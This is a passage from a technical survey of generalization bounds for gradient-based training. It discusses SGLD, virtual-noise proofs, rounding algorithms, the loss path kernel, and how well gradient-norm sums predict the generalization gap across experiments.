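The mean-estimation problem shows a larger benefit from the forecast. With full-batch Langevin noise at β = 1,000 and a training time of 5, the path divergence from a data-free prior is about 125 nats for m = 0 and 12,600 nats for ‖m‖ = 10. Dividing by n, as the generalization bound does, gives 0.125 and 12.6. The forecast from the other 999 examples gives 0.125 in both cases. The noise does not change the expected gap, because both losses have the same curvature.

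Negrea and colleagues also analyse mean estimation, but their worked example omits the term for z from the reference run rather than replacing it with a forecast. The result depends on the size of z, so it still grows as the mean moves away from zero.

Negrea and colleagues call the dependence of earlier bounds on squared gradient norms spurious. They are right about the full-batch part. A further reason is that, with very small steps and no noise, this part is the same for true and random labels, so removing it loses no information that could distinguish the two. The variance part remains and keeps growing over a long run. *Generalization of Gibbs and Langevin Monte Carlo Algorithms in the Interpolation Regime* accordingly describes bounds with random-subset priors as useful only for a limited training time.

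### How much smaller the sums became

Negrea and colleagues trained small networks with SGLD on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, and found that the squared incoherence was between 100 and 10,000 times smaller than the squared length of the minibatch gradient.

Part of this reduction follows from the definitions. If the left-out example is in the batch, ξ is 1/b times its deviation from the forecast. The squared length of ξ then averages about v/b², where v is the variance between examples. The squared length of the minibatch gradient averages ‖ḡ‖² + v/b, which is at least b times as large for any data. The experiments used batches of 100 images for the MNIST and Fashion-MNIST networks and 200 for CIFAR-10. A reduction by a factor of 100 or 200 would therefore appear even if the examples shared no gradient, and only a larger factor is evidence that the forecast works.

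They also estimated the bounds themselves by repeated simulation, using a convolutional network on MNIST. The new bound was clearly tighter than that of Mou and colleagues and stayed below 1 for many more epochs, or passes through the training data. More noise lowered both bounds but raised the training error. With less noise, the network had a training error of 3.2% and a gap of 0.9 percentage points after five epochs. With more noise, the training error was 5.2% and the gap was 0.16 points.

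### Using the earlier steps of the run

Every prior so far predicts the next step from the current weights alone. In *Sharpened Generalization Bounds based on Conditional Mutual Information*, Haghifam, Negrea and colleagues (2020) let the prediction depend on the whole run up to that point.

Their setting, due to Steinke and Zakynthinou, begins with n pairs of examples. For each pair, a fair coin flip selects one example for training, and the other remains unused. The prior may depend on all 2n examples and on every coin flip except one, so the only unknown is which example in the remaining pair was used for training. Let ζ be the difference between the gradients on the two examples in that pair.

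The reference run uses a weighted average of the two candidate gradients. The weights come from a statistical test. At each earlier step, subtracting the predicted movement from the actual one leaves what should be pure Gaussian noise. The correct candidate generally leaves a more plausible noise vector than the wrong one, and the evidence builds up over the run. If e is the weight on the wrong candidate, a step of full-batch training adds (β/4)η‖ζ‖²e²/n² to the KL divergence. For a loss between 0 and 1, this leads to

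expected gap ≤ (1/(√2 n)) E √( β Σₖ η‖ζₖ‖² eₖ² )

where the sum under the root is an average over the randomness of training. Once the test identifies the right candidate, e is near zero and further gradients add almost nothing, however large they are. A large gradient difference raises the bound when it first occurs but also makes the test easier from then on.

The discount stops a bound from growing far beyond 1 but does little for a bound that is already small. The evidence available to the test, measured as the KL divergence between the two hypotheses, is D = (β/(4n²)) Ση‖ζ‖² nats. Without any evidence, e stays at 1/2 and the bound is √(D/2). The test becomes reliable only when D reaches a few nats, and by then √(D/2) is above 1.

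The experiments fit this pattern. Haghifam and colleagues trained four networks with full-batch Langevin noise and estimated three bounds at the end of training. The table gives all values in percentage points.

| Data and network | Measured gap | Li and colleagues | Negrea and colleagues | Haghifam and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, convolutional | 0.55 | 245 | 21 | 17 |
| MNIST, fully connected | 0.88 | 600 | 68 | 45 |
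| Fashion-MNIST, convolutional | 3.7 | 599 | 83 | 48 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 32.9 | 20,754 | 4,113 | 72 |

For the convolutional network on MNIST, the test was barely better than guessing, and the new bound was only slightly below the previous one. On CIFAR-10, where the network overfitted heavily, the test was almost always right after 600 steps. The new bound levelled off at 72 points, while the bound without the test was above 4,000. Optimizing the rule that turns evidence into weights lowered the four values further, to 13, 39, 41 and 63.

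Replacing per-example gradients with incoherence lowered the bound by a factor of 5 to 12. A factor of at least 4 comes from the different constants in the two theorems, so removing the shared gradient contributed very little on CIFAR-10. This is expected for a network whose per-example gradients mostly point in different directions.

The last two bounds also rank the four networks in the order of their gaps. This is weak evidence of predictive power, since there are only four cases and they differ in data or architecture. Both bounds are poor estimates of the gap's size. The bound of Haghifam and colleagues is about twice the gap on CIFAR-10 but 13 to 51 times the gap on the other three networks. The bound of Negrea and colleagues is 22 to 77 times the gap on those three networks and 125 times on CIFAR-10.

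*On Random Subset Generalization Error Bounds and the Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics Algorithm* (Rodríguez-Gálvez, Bassi and colleagues, 2020) extends the method to minibatches. Only steps whose batch includes the uncertain example contribute to the bound, because the real run and the reference run are otherwise identical. In a comparison based on Lipschitz constants, this bound is tighter than that of Negrea and colleagues once the average of e², which is 1/4 without evidence, falls below 1/8.

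They also change the reference step to handle large gradients. Averaging two very different gradients gives a forecast that is far from both, so they instead use a mixture, which follows one of the two candidate gradients at random. If each candidate has probability one half, a step can add at most log 2, or 0.69 nats, no matter how large the gradients are.

For such an undecided forecast, the mixture is better once ‖ζ‖ exceeds about 2.21 b√(2/(βη)). With batches of 100 and a step size of 0.01, this threshold is 99 at β = 1,000 and 3.1 at β = 1,000,000, so the mixture is most useful when β is large and the noise is low. At each step, Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues use whichever forecast gives the smaller contribution.

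### High-probability bounds and recent work

The results above concern the gap averaged over datasets. Luo, Luo and Li (2022), in *Generalization Bounds for Gradient Methods via Discrete and Continuous Prior*, use a subset prior in a PAC-Bayes bound that holds with high probability over the dataset and the split. For full-batch Langevin training, the main term is proportional to

(1/((n − m)m)) × β × (sum over steps of η times the largest squared gradient of any training example)

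With m = n/2, this shrinks as 1/n² if the gradients and the noise stay the same. The bound has no square root, but it multiplies the training error by a constant greater than 1, so it is most useful when that error is small. Using the largest gradient is worse than using the variance, because one badly fitted example can determine the whole sum.

Luo and colleagues also apply the idea to a noiseless algorithm. It follows the gradient of the subset exactly and rounds the correction from the remaining examples towards zero, to a multiple of a fixed precision. On MNIST, with half of the 60,000 images in the subset, the bound on the test error was 2.6% and the actual error was 1.1%. On CIFAR-10, the bound was 19.8% and the actual error was 18%.

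These figures are close, but their closeness may have little to do with the theory of gradients. On MNIST, the theorem's formula would exceed 2.6% if the 30,000 remaining images had caused more than about 28 rounded changes to single weights, in a network with 1.4 million weights trained for 990 steps. Those images therefore had almost no direct influence on training, so they served much like an ordinary held-out set. Luo and colleagues consider this objection and reply that the error on the remaining images was close to the error on the full training set and clearly below the test error.

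*Statistical and Privacy Guarantees for Deep M-Regression via Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics* (2026) still uses a data-free prior, given by a reference run without a gradient, to isolate the effect of all the gradient steps on the distribution of the final weights. Such a prior is simpler to analyse than a data-dependent one, but the resulting bound includes the movement that all datasets share.

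Recent evidence also casts doubt on the variance as a predictor. In *Leveraging Flatness to Improve Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for SGD*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10 with different batch sizes and no added noise. As the batches became smaller, the measured generalization gap fell, but the gradient-variance term in an earlier bound by Wang and Mao rose. Peng and colleagues attribute the mismatch to flatness (low curvature of the loss around the final weights). Smaller batches tend to lead to flatter regions, and the variance reflects this only indirectly. The minibatch bound of Negrea and colleagues contains the variance sum divided by the batch size b, so it would also rise as the batches became smaller unless the variance fell at least as fast as b.

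## Training without added noise

Peng and colleagues trained their networks without added noise, as engineers usually do. The path bounds derived so far do not cover such runs, because each contains a factor of β, which goes to infinity as the noise disappears. Researchers have found four ways to get a finite bound: adding noise only in the proof, treating the random choice of minibatches as noise, rounding the updates, and avoiding KL divergence.

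### Why the KL argument fails

Without noise, each step leads to a single point, so its KL divergence from a reference step that ends elsewhere is infinite, as explained in the first section. The divergence is normally still infinite when minibatches are chosen at random. With batches of one example, a training set of 50,000 examples allows at most 50,000 next points, and a reference distribution chosen without knowledge of the dataset will normally give those exact points zero probability.

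Mutual information can also be infinite when the gap is small. In the mean-estimation problem of the previous section, the expected gap never exceeds 0.10. But without noise, the final weights reveal the average of the training examples to any number of decimal places, so they contain infinite information about the dataset.

### Noise that exists only in the proof

Neu and colleagues leave the algorithm alone and add noise to an imaginary copy of its path:

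w̃ₖ₊₁ = w̃ₖ − η gₖ + √(2η/β) ξₖ

Here gₖ is the minibatch gradient at the real weights wₖ, whereas SGLD would use the gradient at the noisy weights w̃ₖ. Because the copy uses the same gradients as the real run, it always equals the real run plus accumulated noise, which has variance 2T/β in every direction after training time T. The proof doesn't require simulating the copy, and β is a free parameter of the proof rather than a setting of the algorithm.

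On average, the gap at the real weights w equals the gap at the noisy weights w̃ plus a correction:

gap(w) = gap(w̃) + [L_S(w̃) − L_S(w)] − [L_μ(w̃) − L_μ(w)]

The mutual-information argument applies to the first term because the copy is noisy. The bracketed terms are the increases in training loss and population risk that the noise causes. Both are small if the run ends in a flat region, and they nearly cancel if the two losses have similar curvature.

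There is a second cost. The position of the copy does not reveal exactly where the algorithm calculated its gradient, which makes the next step harder to predict. For a loss between 0 and 1, the result is

|expected gap| ≤ √( (β/n) Σₖ η E[Vₖ + Dₖ] ) + |expected correction|

where Vₖ is the squared distance between the minibatch gradient and the population gradient, and Dₖ is the average squared change in the population gradient when the accumulated noise shifts the weights. Neu and colleagues print a factor half as large inside the root, but the steps of their proof give the one shown here.

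The theorem does not require a Lipschitz constant, but the schedules for the step size and the virtual noise must not depend on the data or on the path of the run. The theorem holds for every β, so the best β gives a valid bound without any tuning of the algorithm. For SGLD, both sensitivity terms disappear, but the real noise raises the training loss.

For smooth losses and a single pass through n examples, the bound shrinks as n^(−1/3) with small batches and a step size proportional to 1/n. It shrinks faster, as 1/√n, with batches of about √n examples and a step size proportional to 1/√n. The total training time stays roughly constant in both cases. If the batches are small but the step size is proportional to 1/√n, the part of the bound that contains Dₖ does not shrink.

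Neu and colleagues also acknowledge that their bound improves with larger batches, although larger batches often generalize worse in practice. Peng and colleagues later measured the same kind of mismatch.

### Removing one sensitivity term

Wang and Mao (2021), in *On the Generalization of Models Trained with SGD*, remove Dₖ by choosing a simpler reference. They use the gradient's average over all runs and examples, which is the same vector wherever the noisy copy is, instead of predicting the gradient from the copy's position. Vₖ then measures the gradient's squared distance from this average. Early in training, this distance can be much larger than the distance from the population gradient at the current weights, but the two become similar as the gradients shrink. Dₖ keeps growing as the virtual noise accumulates, so the new bound is usually tighter in long runs.

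They also assume that the noise does not lower the population risk, so that only the rise in training loss remains in the correction. A second-order approximation of that rise is T tr(H)/β, where H is the Hessian at the final weights. For a loss between 0 and 1, this gives

expected gap ≤ √( (β/(8n)) Σₖ η E[Vₖ] ) + T tr(H)/β

More virtual noise makes the first term smaller and the second larger. Suppose a run on 50,000 examples has a training time of 100 and ends where tr(H) = 100. With a variance sum of 198, as in the earlier example, and batches of 128, the sum of ηVₖ is about 1.55.

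| β of the virtual noise | First term | Rise in training loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.06 | 10 | 10.06 |
| 10,000 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| 47,000 | 0.43 | 0.21 | 0.64 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.97 | 0.01 | 1.98 |

The best β is about 47,000. Solving for it in general removes β from the formula:

expected gap ≤ (3/2) ( (R²T/n) × tr(H) × Σₖ η E[Vₖ] )^(1/3)

where R is the sub-Gaussian constant, 1/2 in the example. The bound is finite for ordinary SGD, but halving it takes eight times as much data instead of four. Because of the second-order approximation, it is also an estimate rather than a strict guarantee.

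If the reference gradient is zero, Vₖ becomes the squared length of the minibatch gradient, ‖gₖ‖². The bound then contains the accumulated squared gradient norm multiplied by the training time and the curvature at the end of the run, so two runs with the same sum can have different bounds if one ends in a flatter region. With batches of one example, the accumulated norm is the per-example sum. In the example above, the bound rises from 0.64 to 0.84 for batches of 128, and to 3.2 for batches of one.

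Wang and Mao compared the version with Vₖ to the measured gap, using a network with one hidden layer on MNIST and AlexNet on CIFAR-10. They varied the width of the networks and the share of random labels. In all cases the estimate followed the trend of the gap, and fell as the networks became wider. But they set R to half the range of the individual losses observed during training. Random labels can increase this range, so some of the agreement may come from R instead of the gradients.

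Partohaghighi's 2026 paper continues to use virtual noise, and Peng and colleagues focus on the flatness term.

### Clipping gradients that start to grow

In the same experiments, Wang and Mao found that the variance between gradients often falls, rises and falls again. During the first fall, training and test accuracy improve together. When the variance rises, a gap opens between them, and with noisy labels the network mostly memorizes during this phase. The variance falls again as the network finishes fitting the training set.

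This pattern motivated an algorithm that tracks the smallest minibatch gradient norm so far. When a new gradient's norm exceeds that minimum, the algorithm scales it down to a tenth of the minimum. If large gradients late in training contribute to overfitting, this should reduce the generalization gap.

On MNIST with 20% random labels, test accuracy stayed at about 80% with clipping, and the gap between training and test accuracy narrowed considerably. The test labels were also 20% random, so even a perfect digit classifier would score only about 82%. On clean data, clipping gave no significant improvement. Wang and Mao conjecture that memorizing true labels does not hurt accuracy on new examples the way memorizing random labels does.

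Clipping is an intervention, so it gives stronger evidence than a correlation, but it changes more than the accumulated squared gradient norm. When steps shrink to a tenth of their previous length, the network almost stops learning, so clipping may work here as a form of early stopping. Comparing the clipped run with one that stops when the gradients begin to grow would help separate this effect from that of the smaller accumulated norm.

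Clipping also makes some theorems easier to prove. *Tight Generalization Error Bounds for Stochastic Gradient Descent in Non-convex Learning* (2025) derives bounds for clipped SGD that require only a bounded or sub-Gaussian loss, without the usual assumptions on gradient size.

### Treating minibatch noise as a diffusion

SGD already has some randomness, because a minibatch gradient differs from the full-batch gradient. Wang and Mao (2022), in *Two Facets of SDE Under an Information-Theoretic Lens*, replace this difference with Gaussian noise of the same covariance:

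wₖ₊₁ = wₖ − η ḡₖ + η Cₖ^(1/2) ξₖ

Here ḡₖ is the full-batch gradient and Cₖ is the covariance of the minibatch gradient, which is roughly the covariance between examples divided by the batch size. As the step size shrinks, the update becomes a diffusion whose noise depends on the current weights. In experiments, the standard image networks ResNet-18 and VGG-11 performed very similarly when trained with SGD and with the Gaussian version.

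Each step now has a Gaussian distribution, so the KL argument works again. Suppose the reference step follows a gradient r, chosen without the dataset, and its noise has the same variance in all d directions. With the best choice of that variance, the average divergence for one step is

½ ( d log(h/d) − log det C ), where h = ‖ḡ − r‖² + tr(C)

with h and log det C averaged over datasets. The expected gap is then at most √(2R²/n) times the square root of the total over all steps.

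If r is zero and each batch contains one example, then tr(C) is the variance between examples. By the identity in the first section, h becomes

h = ‖ḡ‖² + (1/n) Σᵢ ‖gᵢ − ḡ‖² = (1/n) Σᵢ ‖gᵢ‖²

This is the average squared norm of the per-example gradients. Wang and Mao conclude that controlling gradient norms along the training path can control generalization, and they cite gradient clipping and gradient penalties as consistent with this result.

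The formula supports this conclusion only partly. The gradients (3, 0), (0, 3) and (3, 3) have an average squared length of 12, and the determinant of their covariance is 3. The step therefore contributes ½(2 log 6 − log 3), or about 1.24 nats. Doubling all three gradients raises both the average squared length and the determinant to 48, and the contribution is still 1.24 nats. The noise comes from the gradients, so it grows with them and hides the larger movement just as well. The bound depends on the gradients' size relative to their noise, not on their absolute size.

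The step size drops out of the bound for the same reason, so halving it and taking twice as many steps roughly doubles the sum, even though the training time stays the same. The bound also keeps growing as long as training continues, even if the gradients are very small.

A more serious restriction is that C must have noise in every direction. A covariance calculated from n gradients has noise in at most n − 1 directions. With 50,000 examples and a million weights, at least 950,001 directions have none, so the bound is infinite. Wang and Mao acknowledge the requirement and suggest that analyzing a smaller subspace might avoid it.

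They also prove a tighter version of the bound, in which the reference noise has the same shape as the covariance of gradients on fresh examples. Each step's contribution then depends on how much this covariance differs from the covariance on the training examples, and the gradient norm no longer appears. In their experiments, estimates of this version were lower than estimates of their 2021 bound.

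### Rounding the updates

Each step of Luo and colleagues' rounding algorithm, described in the previous section, changes each weight by the gradient step for a subset of the training data plus an integer multiple of the precision ε.

The reference run follows the same subset but draws these whole numbers at random, with the probability of a number a proportional to p^(a²) for some small p. Zero is by far the most likely value. Because the real run is deterministic, the KL divergence is the logarithm of one over the probability that the reference run makes the same moves. This is finite because every whole number has a positive probability.

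For a network with d weights and a run of K steps, Luo and colleagues choose p = 1/(dK). The total divergence is then at most

3 + log(dK) × Σₖ ‖aₖ‖²

where the vector aₖ contains the whole numbers at step k. One weight that moves by one unit at one step costs log(dK) nats, which is what it takes to specify one weight and one step out of all dK combinations. For the MNIST network, with 1.4 million weights and 990 steps, the cost is about 21 nats.

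Since rounding is towards zero, ‖aₖ‖² is at most (η²/ε²) times the squared difference between the full-batch gradient and the subset gradient. The theorem uses this larger quantity, which resembles the squared incoherence of Negrea and colleagues. The precision ε takes the place of the noise level, and the theorem's bound goes to infinity as ε goes to zero and the algorithm approaches ordinary gradient descent.

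The experiments used coarse precision. In the MNIST run, the initial step size and the precision were both 0.005, so the remaining images could affect a weight only if the two gradients differed by at least 1 for that weight. On CIFAR-10, the difference had to be at least 4. The step size fell during both runs, which raised these thresholds. This helps explain why the remaining images had so little direct influence on training.

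Luo and colleagues report that their bound distinguishes datasets with different shares of random labels, but an ordinary held-out set would also distinguish them. They call finding a comparable bound for plain gradient descent and SGD an important open problem.

### The loss path kernel

In *Generalization Bound of Gradient Flow through Training Trajectory and Data-dependent Kernel*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) bound the generalization gap of gradient flow by measuring how flexible the set of possible final loss functions is. The bound requires no added noise because it does not use KL divergence.

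A kernel is a function that measures how similar two examples are. The loss path kernel compares their gradients throughout the run:

K(z, z′) = ∫₀ᵀ ⟨∇ℓ(w_t, z), ∇ℓ(w_t, z′)⟩ dt

It is large if steps that lower the loss on one example also tend to lower the loss on the other. Under gradient flow, the loss on any example z changes at the rate −⟨∇ℓ(w_t, z), ∇L_S(w_t)⟩. Since ∇L_S is the average gradient over the training examples, integrating gives

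ℓ(w_T, z) = ℓ(w₀, z) − (1/n) Σᵢ K(z, zᵢ)

The final loss on z is its initial loss minus its average similarity to the training examples. This has a useful geometric form. Let Φ(z) stand for the whole history of the gradient on z, treated as one long vector, so that K(z, z′) is the inner product of Φ(z) and Φ(z′). Then

ℓ(w_T, z) = ℓ(w₀, z) + ⟨u, Φ(z)⟩, where u = −(1/n) Σᵢ Φ(zᵢ)

The squared length of u is the integral of ‖∇L_S‖², which is the full-batch sum. By the loss identity, it equals the fall in training loss.

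The next step uses Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a set of functions can match random signs. Each training example gets a random sign sᵢ of +1 or −1, and we find the function in the set whose values agree best with the signs. A flexible set can match almost any signs, so it is likely to overfit. For losses between 0 and 1, the generalization gap of every function in the set is at most twice the complexity, plus a small term that depends on the confidence level.

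Suppose the set contains all functions of the form above with a vector u of length at most B. The best match for a given set of signs points in the direction of Σᵢ sᵢΦ(zᵢ), and its total agreement is B‖Σᵢ sᵢΦ(zᵢ)‖. On average, the products of different random signs cancel, so the mean squared length of this sum is Σᵢ‖Φ(zᵢ)‖². The complexity is therefore at most

(B/n) √( Σᵢ ‖Φ(zᵢ)‖² ) = (B/n) √( Σᵢ ∫₀ᵀ ‖∇ℓ(w_t, zᵢ)‖² dt )

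Doubling this and setting B to the length of u gives the quantity that Chen and colleagues call Γ:

Γ = (2/n) √(L_S(w₀) − L_S(w_T)) √( Σᵢ ∫₀ᵀ ‖∇ℓ(w_t, zᵢ)‖² dt )

In the terms used here, it combines two of the three sums:

Γ = 2 √( full-batch sum × per-example sum / n )

When the training loss falls from 1 to 0 on 50,000 examples, a per-example sum of 200 gives a Γ of about 0.13. If all examples had identical gradients, the per-example sum would be 1 and Γ would be 0.009. If the gradients were orthogonal, the sum would be 50,000 and Γ would be 2. Two runs that start and end at the same training loss have the same full-batch sum, so any difference in Γ between true and random labels comes from the per-example sum.

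Γ includes the gradient that all datasets share, which the methods in the previous section removed. In the mean-estimation problem with 1,000 examples, the gap is 0.10 whether the mean is zero or has length 10. After 100 units of time, Γ is about 1.4 in the first case and 45 in the second. The theorem does not apply to this problem because the loss is not between 0 and 1, but the calculation shows how much the formula can depend on movement that does not affect the gap.

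Γ can level off if the network fits every training example. Chen and colleagues show that for very wide networks, whose kernel hardly changes during training, Γ approaches a finite limit, which is smaller when all parts of the training error shrink at similar rates.

### The terms beyond Γ

The derivation above treats the kernel as fixed, but the kernel depends on the training path, which depends on the dataset. A complete proof has to cover the kernels that other datasets would have produced. Chen and colleagues do this by showing that changing one example moves the path only slightly. They assume that the loss is between 0 and 1, that its gradient has length at most L, and that the gradient differs between any two points by at most M times the distance between them.

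If the training loss is convex, two runs that differ in one example are at most 2Lt/n apart after time t. For non-convex losses, which include those of neural networks, the limit is (2L/(Mn))(e^(Mt) − 1), which grows exponentially. The full result is

gap ≤ Γ + remainder + 3√( log(4n/δ) / (2n) )

For non-convex losses, the remainder is of order e^(T/2)/n^(3/4) or √(T/n), whichever is smaller. The first form is small only in short runs. It is of order 1/√n when T is about log √n, which for 50,000 examples is only 5.4 units of time, or 540 steps of size 0.01.

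After that, the remainder is of order √(T/n), because the gradients on other datasets are replaced with their largest possible length, L. Γ is at most of order L√(T/n), so the remainder is of the same order as Γ's largest possible value, and it is larger than Γ if the measured gradients are well below L. For long runs, the bound therefore depends again on the Lipschitz constant L, which the measured gradients were supposed to replace.

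Chen and colleagues also cover a version of SGD in which each minibatch drives the flow for one unit of time. The bound for this version has an even worse remainder, of order T/√n up to logarithmic factors. In either setting, a graph of Γ omits terms of the bound that can be as large as Γ or larger.

### Experiments with Γ

In the first experiment, Chen and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer of 400 units to distinguish cats from dogs, using 4,000 CIFAR-10 images and full-batch gradient descent. They estimated Γ by adding up the squared gradients from every step. Both Γ and the measured gap rose at first and then levelled off. An older bound based on the norms of the final weights gave 12,557, far above Γ.

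The run took 8,000 steps of size 0.01, so T was 80. This is well above log √4,000, which is about 4, so the second form of the remainder applies. The factor √(T/n) is 0.14 before it is multiplied by any constants. At 95% confidence, the last term of the bound adds another 0.12. The agreement in the graph is therefore evidence about how well Γ predicts the gap, but not much evidence about the size of the guarantee.

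The second experiment trained ResNet-18 on all of CIFAR-10, using SGD with batches of 128 and a step size of 0.001. The network first learned useful features and then overfitted, and Γ correlated well with the gap over the 50 epochs. Chen and colleagues saw similar behaviour with the deeper ResNet-34 and with smaller networks on CIFAR-10 and MNIST. The ResNet-18 run used about 19,550 batches, so T/√n is about 87 if T counts batches, as in the theorem, or about 0.09 before constants and logarithms if T is the accumulated step size, as in the first experiment.

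These curves are a fairly weak test. Under gradient flow Γ can never fall, because both of its factors accumulate, and the gap also tends to rise during training, so some correlation over a single run is almost inevitable. In the cat-and-dog experiment, Γ levelled off when the gap did, which is more informative.

In the third experiment, Chen and colleagues compared separate runs of the cat-and-dog training with increasing shares of random labels, and both Γ and the measured gap increased with the share. They explain that more random labels force larger gradients during training. The result agrees with the random-label experiments of Li and colleagues, although here the training had no added noise, and it again depends on the per-example gradients. As in those experiments, the number of steps needed to fit the labels might rank the runs equally well.

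Chen and colleagues suggest using Γ instead of test data to choose when to stop training. Γ only rises, so it cannot indicate a stopping point by itself. A natural rule would be to stop when the training loss plus Γ is smallest, but this works only if Γ has about the right size as well as the right trend.

### Ordinary step sizes and Adam

Real training takes steps too large for gradient flow to describe it exactly. According to Chen and colleagues, *Beyond Lipschitz* (Nikolakakis et al., 2022) had already bounded the expected gap for full-batch gradient descent on smooth losses. That bound depends on gradient norms along the trajectory and on how far the final training loss is from its minimum. It holds on average over datasets, while the result of Chen and colleagues holds with high probability for a single dataset.

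*Generalization Bounds of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) studies plain SGD on networks in which multiplying all the weights by a constant multiplies the output by a fixed power of that constant.

Chen and colleagues say their analysis does not cover SGD with large step sizes or Adam, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each weight. Because Adam rescales the gradient, the raw gradient norm no longer determines how far the weights move, so a bound would probably need a different sum. The next section describes a heuristic version for Adam that Dupuis and colleagues use in their experiments with diffusion models.

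## What is measured across real training runs

Chen and colleagues found a close match between Γ and the generalization gap mostly within single runs, where both curves rise and so are bound to agree to some extent. In *Exact information accounting for SGD methods*, Balsubramani (2026) tracked the accumulated squared gradient norm in 150 runs on the standard datasets Adult and Covertype. On logarithmic scales, the sum followed a straight line against the step count, with at most 0.4% of the variance unexplained. In runs like these, the step count would track the gap about as well as the accumulated norm does.

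A harder test is to compare separate runs and check whether those that accumulate a larger sum also have a larger gap. To make the runs differ, experimenters have to change something such as the learning rate (step size), the batch size or the optimizer, and each of these can affect the gap in ways other than through the sum.

### Diffusion models with Langevin noise

The Gaussian-mixture experiment of Dupuis and colleagues comes closest to the conditions of the theorems. Its small network had three blocks, each with two hidden layers of 32 units. Every run took 100,000 full-batch steps. At each noise level, they combined five step sizes, from 0.0002 to 0.005, with five dataset sizes, from 512 to 8,192.

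The quantity √(ηβG/n), where G is the average squared gradient norm over the run, correlated well with the gap but was much larger. Some of the correlation may come from the step size η and the number of training examples n, since √(η/n) would vary by a factor of 20 across the grid even if G were identical in every run. More data normally shrinks the gap, and a larger step size means more training when the number of steps is fixed. Accumulated training time ranged from 20 to 500 units here. Dupuis and colleagues graph the results but don't compare them with √(η/n) alone, so the contribution of the gradients is unknown.

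G also depends on the dataset size n. Each step used every training example, but the gradient was still random because the algorithm drew a new noise level and noise vector for each example. This randomness adds a term proportional to 1/n to the squared gradient norm.

### Diffusion models with Adam

Adam adds no Langevin noise, so there is no inverse temperature β to put into the formula. Dupuis and colleagues use b/η as a rough substitute, where b is the batch size and η is the step size, because the variance of a minibatch gradient is about proportional to 1/b. The step size then cancels, and for a fixed dataset only the product bG remains.

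They also changed how they calculate G. The runs on images of butterflies and flowers lasted 200,000 steps, but G is the average over only the last 200 gradients. They wanted to leave out the noisy gradients of early training and describe the minimum the run had reached. So bG reflects only the end of training, not the sum over the whole run.

In the plots, bG correlated very well with the gap for both sets of images. Dupuis and colleagues give no correlation coefficients, but they list the losses and settings of 16 runs on the flower images, which combine four learning rates with four batch sizes. These are enough to calculate Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the runs have the same order by both quantities and −1 if the orders are opposite.

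| Quantity | Rank correlation with the gap | With the test loss |
|---|---|---|
| bG, the quantity in the graphs | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| b/η, the substitute for β | 0.97 | 0.83 |
| b, the batch size alone | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| ηG | −0.06 | 0.36 |
| Spread of the weights late in training | 0.95 | 0.73 |

The ratio b/η ranks the gaps better than bG does, although it involves no gradients. Since bG is the product of b/η and ηG, multiplying by ηG makes the ranking worse. By itself, ηG is what a typical late step adds to a sum of squared gradient norms weighted by step size, and it is unrelated to the gap. Gradients may help predict the test loss, which bG predicts best, but 16 runs on one dataset are too few to be sure that the difference between 0.90 and 0.83 is real.

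The correlation between G and the gap comes from differences in learning rate. At a fixed batch size, runs with smaller learning rates had a larger G and a larger gap, so G ranks 23 of the 24 pairs correctly. At a fixed learning rate, runs with larger batches had a smaller G but a larger gap, so G ranks all 24 pairs in the wrong order. Multiplying G by the batch size b corrects the order of all 24. On CIFAR-10, Peng and colleagues saw the same conflict between learning-rate and batch-size results for the gradient-variance term in a bound.

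The amount of training is another confounder. Because every run took the same number of steps, the runs with batches of 128 went through the flower images about 25,000 times, and those with batches of 4 about 780 times. The training loss was around 0.007 with batches of 128 and 0.027 with batches of 4.

The last row of the table comes from a different theory, which relates the gap to the geometry of the training path. After training each model, Dupuis and colleagues ran 5,000 more steps and calculated the length of the shortest tree linking all the weight vectors visited in those steps, using a distance that depends on the data. This length ranks the gaps about as well as b/η does.

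Dupuis and colleagues repeated the experiment on MNIST with runs of 500,000 steps. The correlation between bG and the generalization gap was strong for most settings, but some runs did not fit the pattern, and these differed in their training loss. They conclude that gradient norms are more informative once a model is close to convergence.

### Gradient norms and training accuracy

In image classification, the norm of the current gradient can track training accuracy much more closely than accuracy on new data. Hölzl, Rueckert and Kaissis (2025), in *Gradient-Weight Alignment as a Train-Time Proxy for Generalization in Classification Tasks*, trained a network until it overfitted on CIFAR-10-N, a version of CIFAR-10 with realistic labelling errors. Over the course of training, the gradient norm had a rank correlation of 0.90 with training accuracy but only 0.24 with accuracy on held-out validation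 images. For the last layer's gradients alone, the correlations were 1.0 and about 0.48.

These numbers are weaker evidence about the generalization gap than they seem, because the gap is training accuracy minus validation accuracy. Suppose validation accuracy stays at 80% while training accuracy climbs from 85% to 100%. The gap widens from 5 to 20 points. A quantity that follows training accuracy would predict this gap very well and still be useless for predicting validation accuracy. The test also uses the norm at each moment instead of an accumulated sum, and it follows training over time rather than comparing runs.

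Gradient norms can also be very uneven, which is a more direct problem for the sums. In an experiment with ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, the distribution of per-example norms peaked at 7,160 in epoch 12. One example with a gradient norm of 7,160 adds as much to the per-example sum of squared norms as 51 million examples with a norm of 1. The average norm also changed differently during training in ConvNeXt than in a vision transformer, although both networks generalized.

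Hölzl and colleagues propose using the direction of the gradients instead of their length. For each training example, they calculate the cosine of the angle between the last layer's weights and the direction in which that example would move them. They average the cosines over the examples and reduce the result if a few examples have extreme values. In the overfitting run, this alignment score had a correlation of 0.97 with validation accuracy and 0.56 with training accuracy. Across separate CIFAR-10 runs with different amounts of label noise, the highest average alignment during a run correlated strongly with its final test accuracy for both architectures.

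They also tested gradient disparity, the average distance between the gradients of two minibatches, which is closely related to the variance sum. It was proposed with two rules for deciding when to stop training. The first consistently stopped too early, and the second hardly ever triggered. For a vision transformer on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, stopping by gradient disparity gave a test accuracy of 67.2%, compared with 73.0% using a validation set and 73.3% using the alignment score.

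### Ten optimizers on two networks

The choice of optimizer also changes the training path, often without much effect on the final training loss. Balsubramani compares such paths using the fraction

Σₖ ‖Δₖ‖² / ( Σₖ ‖Δₖ‖² + ‖w_K − w₀‖² )

where Δₖ is the change in the weights at step k, and w_K − w₀ is the change over the whole run. For plain SGD, Δₖ is −ηgₖ, so with a constant step size Σₖ‖Δₖ‖² is η times the usual sum Σₖ η‖gₖ‖².

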